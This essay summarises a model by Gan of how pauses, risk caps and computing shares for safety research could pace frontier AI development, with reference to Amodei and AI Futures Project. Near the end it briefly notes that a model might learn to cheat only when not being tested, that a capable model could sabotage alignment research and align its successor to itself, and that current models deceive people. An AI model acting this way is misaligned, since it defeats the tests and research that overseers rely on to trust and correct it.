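Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, focuses more on what companies would do with the extra time. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models available then could teach researchers little about dangerous AI. Today's models can teach them far more, he argues, so an extra year or two of work on alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would also use the time for testing, running operations more carefully and studying what happens inside the models. His follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes laws that include speed limits on AI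 that improves itself, but he still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable.

A forum post, *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary*, also says that six-month training pauses have significant downsides. It instead proposes a hard cap on the computing power that companies use for their own research.

Most of these plans rely on safety research to reduce risk over time. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan works out how productive that research would have to be.

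### A company with three uses for its chips

Gan's model begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. The company puts 50 percent of its computing power into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. Its total computing power doubles every six months, so a constant share supports more and more research.

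Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which lowers the hazard rate:

λ = (h + kv) × e^(−S).

Here h is the state risk per month from having a model as capable as the current one, k is the transition risk per unit of capability gained, and v is the speed of progress. Both h and k can change as the models improve. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard. In the basic version, knowledge never goes out of date, so early work protects against every later model.

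Extra chips speed up learning, but with diminishing returns. If s is the share of computing power that goes to safety, knowledge grows each month by

σ × [½ + ½√(s/0.05)],

where σ (sigma) is the amount learned per month at the usual 5 percent share. The first half stands for learning that needs no dedicated chips, such as watching how customers use a model. Moving every chip into safety multiplies the share by 20 but the speed of learning by only 2.7.

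The numbers come from AI Futures Project, which supposes "for the sake of example" that full speed carries a 75 percent risk of losing control of AI permanently, and that a well-run risk cap would lower this to about 40 percent. Gan adds the assumption that the 40 percent results from a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual share. This requires σ to be 0.086, so each month of ordinary safety work removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Below, "the fitted productivity" refers to this value of σ.

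### What a month of delay is worth

Suppose the company stops improving its models for a month, then continues exactly as it would have without the pause. Let m be the knowledge it gains in that month, R the remaining cumulative hazard, and w the hazard rate during the pause.

The pause adds w to the cumulative hazard, because the existing model may cause a catastrophe in the meantime. It also multiplies every later hazard by e^(−m), which is roughly 1 − m, and so removes about mR. The month is worth having when

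mR > w,

that is, when the knowledge gained times the hazard still ahead exceeds the hazard of standing still.

At the start, m is 0.086, R is 1.386 (the cumulative hazard that gives a 75 percent risk) and w is only 0.002. A month of delay therefore removes about 0.117 of cumulative hazard. For a pause of n months, the reduction is

(mR − w) × (1 − e^(−mn))/m.

With twelve months, the reduction is 0.875, which leaves 0.511 and corresponds to a 40 percent risk. Gan used that 40 percent figure to choose σ, so the calculation simply reproduces it.

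A pause becomes less valuable as development proceeds. The existing models become more dangerous, so w rises, and less danger remains for new knowledge to prevent, so R falls. In the example, three quarters of the hazard comes in the last three months. A pause with the usual safety share is no longer worthwhile after month 15.9. Moving the idle research chips to safety extends this limit to month 16.7. If every chip serves customers during the pause, including those that normally do safety research, the company learns half as fast and the limit falls to month 14.8.

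Gan acknowledges that Binder's 2021 model of AI deployment and Bostrom's work on timing rest on the same comparison. In Binder's model, the danger of waiting comes from the background risk of extinction, whereas in Gan's model it comes from AI that the company has already built.

### How long safety takes at the least

A regulator might promise to cap the monthly risk and also to limit the delay so that a foreign rival doesn't catch up. AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, so Gan allows 12 months of delay, or 30 months of development in all. The cap is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each.

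Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state risk of 2.82 a month, 57 times the cap. To cut it 57-fold, S has to reach the natural logarithm of 57, about 4.05. The fastest possible learning, with every chip in safety research, adds 0.086 × 2.74, or 0.236, a month. The company therefore needs at least

4.05 / 0.236 = 17.2 months.

The minimum of 17.2 months fits within the 30 months if the fitted research productivity is right. If research is half as productive, the minimum doubles to about 34 months, and both promises can't be kept under any rule. The minimum reaches 30 months when productivity is 0.57 of the fitted value (17.2/30). Pausing or reordering the work can't shorten the minimum, which already assumes that every chip is used for safety research the whole time.

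A stricter cap takes longer to meet. With the original example's cap of 1 percent per company, the minimum is about 19 months and the break-even is 0.64. Each further halving of the cap adds almost three months.

The level of danger matters only relative to the cap. If full speed carried a risk of 5 percent and the cap stayed the same, the company would need to cut the final hazard only roughly in half, which would take just over three months. Gan instead lowers the cap in proportion to the danger, so the 57-fold cut and the break-even of 0.57 don't change. A regulator who doubts the 75 percent figure can promise the same cap more easily, but she gains nothing if her optimism leads her to tighten it.

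A company could keep both promises and still have a 77 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, if it stayed exactly at the cap for all 30 months.

### Learn, then replay

The minimum of 17.2 months leaves no chips for developing AI. Under Gan's workable policy, "learn, then replay", the company devotes all of its computing power to safety research for up to a year, then follows the original development path a year late.

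The replay takes only a small share of the company's computing power, because that power quadruples during the year of learning. An eighth of the company's chips can now do the capability research that half of them would have done at the start, so the other seven eighths can continue with safety research. Customers receive nothing until month 30.

This policy barely meets both promises when productivity is 0.69 of the fitted value. The first year adds 1.96 to S and the replay adds 2.78, for a total of 4.74. That exceeds the earlier minimum of 4.05 because a company that is still advancing also faces transition risk, which doubles the final hazard here. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan can neither find a policy that works nor show that none exists.

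| Policy | Lowest productivity that keeps both promises | Five-year services lost | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn for a year, then put all spare chips into safety | 0.69 | 13% | 8% at 0.69, 2% at fitted productivity |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then put 40% into safety | 1.00 | 4.1% | 8% at fitted productivity |
| Learn for a year, then put 5% into safety | 1.08 | 4.7% | 9% at fitted productivity |

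A regulator who can rule out low productivity can therefore promise the same cap for less than a third of the cost. Measuring safety productivity would be of large benefit even if it didn't change how productive the research was.

The sacrifice might feel larger than 13 percent, because customers lose all services for the first half of the five years. The figure is low because services in the second half are worth far more, with more chips and better models. If full-speed development took 36 months instead of 18, customers would lose 43 percent of five-year services under the same policy.

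Gan doesn't convert services into welfare, but a rough comparison is possible. Suppose losing the services were as bad as losing 13 percent of all consumption for five years, or 0.65 of a year's consumption. At Jones's value of 180 years' consumption per life, reducing extinction risk by about 0.4 percentage points would offset that loss. The policy would cut the risk from 75 percent to 8 percent, or from 5 percent to about 0.3 percent, which is far more than needed in either case. But the comparison treats a permanent loss of control as equivalent to extinction, and it depends completely on safety research being productive enough.

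### If safety research achieves little

When research adds nothing to S, slowing down buys no protection and usually just prolongs the state risk.

Gan's version of the minimum shares leaves 7.7 percent of computing power for capability research, which lengthens development from 18 to 30 months. If safety research achieves nothing, this raises the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Requiring companies to use older models for research raises it by 16.8 points. That rule slows progress most near the end of development, when having the models around is most dangerous.

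A 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if nobody learns anything, because the company accumulates chips while it waits and later passes through the dangerous levels faster. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk. The benefit of an early pause depends on Gan's assumption that doubling the speed only doubles the transition risk per month. If doubling the speed raises that risk by more, the accumulated chips could make the pause harmful, which is a common objection to pauses.

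Slowing capability research can be worthwhile even if safety research is not very productive. In a companion paper on where safety chips should come from, Gan finds that a small cut in capability research lowers the risk once safety research has about 16 percent of the fitted productivity, far below the 57 percent needed to promise both the cap and the deadline.

A cap on monthly risk can backfire if safety research is unproductive. At half the fitted productivity, a company that slows down just enough to obey the cap takes 25 months longer to reach its goals, and total risk rises by 6.6 points because the monthly risks add up over the longer period. Fixed shares of computing power have the opposite weakness, since the delay they cause is known in advance but their effect on safety is not.

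Gan compares the rules under ten assumptions about how safety research might work. Minimum shares lower the risk under all ten, by 15 to 71 points, and so does an early pause with extra safety research. The cap lowers the risk by 74 points in the best case, more than either of the other rules, but raises it by 24 points in the worst.

### When a later pause is better

AI Futures Project objects to keeping the shares of computing power for capability and safety research constant, because this slows AI development mostly while AI is still fairly weak. It would prefer to slow down late, when the danger is greater and more capable AI can help with alignment.

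In Gan's basic model, safety research is better done early, because the knowledge gained protects against everything that follows. Waiting can be better if safety research becomes more productive as the models improve, or if lessons from weak models lose their value for stronger ones. The table shows the effect of a 12-month pause that moves the research chips to safety work.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that stays useful to the end | Best month to pause | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
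|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

A substantial delay is worthwhile only with both changes together, and even then the benefit is about three points. Losing half of the early knowledge does much more harm than pausing at the wrong time.

If models from 2023 taught researchers as little about today's models as Amodei's comparison with bacteria suggests, today's models may also teach them little about much stronger ones. His argument for pausing now rather than in 2023 could then also support pausing even later. He would presumably answer that current models already deceive people and act on their own, so they resemble future systems in the ways that matter. That is plausible, but it can't be tested until those systems exist.

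A risk cap also limits how long a company can wait before pausing, since a later pause can't undo a month in which the company already broke the cap. In the last row of the table, where the cap is 0.15 a month, the company has to pause by month 15.8 to stay within the cap, but no sooner than month 13.5, because before then it can't learn enough in a year.

### Should customers or capability research give up the chips?

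Extra safety research needs chips now used for other work. Gan's companion paper compares taking them from customer service with taking them from capability research, assuming the company does the same additional safety work in both cases. Taking chips from capability research also delays more capable AI, which gives researchers more time but makes customers wait for better service.

The wait means that customers get improved models later. They may also have to wait for the chips themselves, because a company that has reached its goal no longer needs half of its computing power for capability research. If customers can use those chips at once, their share of computing power rises to 95 percent, so they lose a lot with each month of delay. They lose much less if the chips are suited only to training.

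The comparison below starts from a company that already puts 14.8 percent of its computing power into safety and leaves 35.2 percent for customers. It shows what one more percentage point for safety would achieve and the sacrifice required, measured in days of average service.

| Who gives up the chips | Fall in cumulative hazard | Cost if customers can use freed chips later | Cost if they can't |
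|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 6.9 days | 6.9 days |
| Capability research | 0.041 | 11.6 days | 6.5 days |

Giving safety research another percentage point of computing power lowers the extinction hazard by a quarter more if the point is taken from capability research than if it is taken from customers. But when customers can use the freed chips, they lose about two thirds more if the point comes from capability research, so taking it from customers is better. When customers can't use the freed chips, taking it from capability research is better. The two options are equally good if customers would end up with 63.5 percent of all chips.

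In the main case, Gan assumes that freed chips go to customers, so the chips for safety research should come from those that would otherwise serve customers. This shift should happen early, because knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger, while chips serve customers better later, once models have improved. Doing more of the safety work early cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, and customers lose the equivalent of about two months of average service. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers the risk by less than one further percentage point.

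This answer may not fit real companies. It assumes that capability research uses half of the computing power, and it reverses when that share is above about 64 percent, because a company that uses so much for research can cut it with less delay. Gan reports that at least 73 percent of Anthropic's spending on computing in 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers, which would mean that computing power for safety should come from capability research. But elsewhere the paper says that customers' share could be as high as 38 percent, which would put the company close to the 64 percent threshold. The 73 percent may also include uses other than capability research.

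The best source of chips for safety research also depends on how many it needs. Each further cut to customer service hurts customers more, because they have fewer chips left. If society were willing to give up about a third of AI services during the transition, instead of a ninth, capability research would be the better source whatever happened to the freed chips. A small safety programme can reasonably take its chips from customer service, but a very large one probably has to take them from capability research and slow AI down.

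### Why nobody knows how productive safety research is

Gan notes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard. Amodei's claim that current models are a "gold mine" for researchers is a reason to expect more progress than in 2023, but it doesn't include a rate of progress.

Researchers can count failures in tests but not catastrophes. Suppose a new training method halves how often a model tries to cheat in an evaluation. If half of the extinction hazard comes from the same tendency, and the method works equally well on future models, the hazard falls by a quarter. That would be worth more than three months of ordinary safety work at the fitted productivity. If only a tenth of the hazard comes from that tendency, the hazard falls by 5 percent, which is worth less than three weeks. Researchers can't tell from the experiment which case is true. The method might also teach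 the model to cheat only when nobody is testing it, in which case the measured improvement wouldn't be real.

AI systems that do safety research add to the uncertainty. They could run many more experiments than people can, and AI Futures Project expects smarter AIs to be useful for alignment. But it also worries that a capable enough model could sabotage the research and align its successor to itself, which is one reason for its rule about older research models. If people couldn't check the results, ten times as many experiments would not mean ten times as much protection, so the number of experiments or papers is a poor substitute for σ.

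Small changes in the judgements behind σ can reverse the conclusions. If a 12-month pause would lower the risk from 75 percent to 60 percent rather than 40, safety research would be less than half as productive as Gan assumes, and no rule could satisfy both the cap and the deadline. It's hard to see what current evidence could persuade someone who believes 60 percent to accept 40.

thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts the optimistic view altogether. The post accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice. But it says that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that good operations and moderate caution can make the risks from much more powerful AI acceptable. In Gan's terms, safety research could be productive now and nearly useless for the last and most dangerous models, and success with current models would not reveal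 this.

### Safety work that makes AI more capable

So far, we have assumed that safety research affects only safety. In practice, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, and the same experiment can help with both safety and capability. AI Futures Project thinks most research will probably be a mixture of the two.

Gan's value of a month gives a simple test for such work. A project that brings dangerous AI forward by a month leaves one less month for ordinary safety research. Early in development, when waiting carries almost no danger, the project lowers the risk only if researchers learn more from it than they would have learned in that month anyway. At the fitted productivity, it must reduce the later hazard by more than about 8 percent. Near the end, when waiting another month does more harm than good, a project can lower the risk even if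 researchers learn less from it than that.

Safety research may speed up capability only modestly. AI Futures Project assumes in its forecasts that safety research advances capability a fifth as much as capability research using the same chips. In the companion paper's main case, where the safety share rises from 5 to 14.8 percent using chips that had served customers, a side effect of this size would end development only about six days sooner. The side effect matters more when capability research gets very little computing power. If 70 percent of computing power goes to serving customers, 25 percent to safety and 5 percent to capability, development takes about 33 months under Gan's formula, up from 18. The side effect shortens this to about 28 months, enough for the company to meet the 30-month limit.

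The size of the side effect also affects how much a regulator needs to know in advance. Gan finds that fixing the shares before learning how safety research works does little harm, unless that research also advances capability. In that case, the regulator doesn't know how much service customers will lose, and may choose shares that turn out to be unaffordable.

Companies would have a reason to label capability research as safety. To discourage this, AI Futures Project would make them publish the code and results of any research they count towards the safety minimum. A company that used those chips for capability would then pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But companies might keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the research less relevant to the models people actually use. The group would therefore start with a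 minimum of about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if all of it went to capability, and raise it to perhaps 25 percent once the rules seemed to be producing safety.
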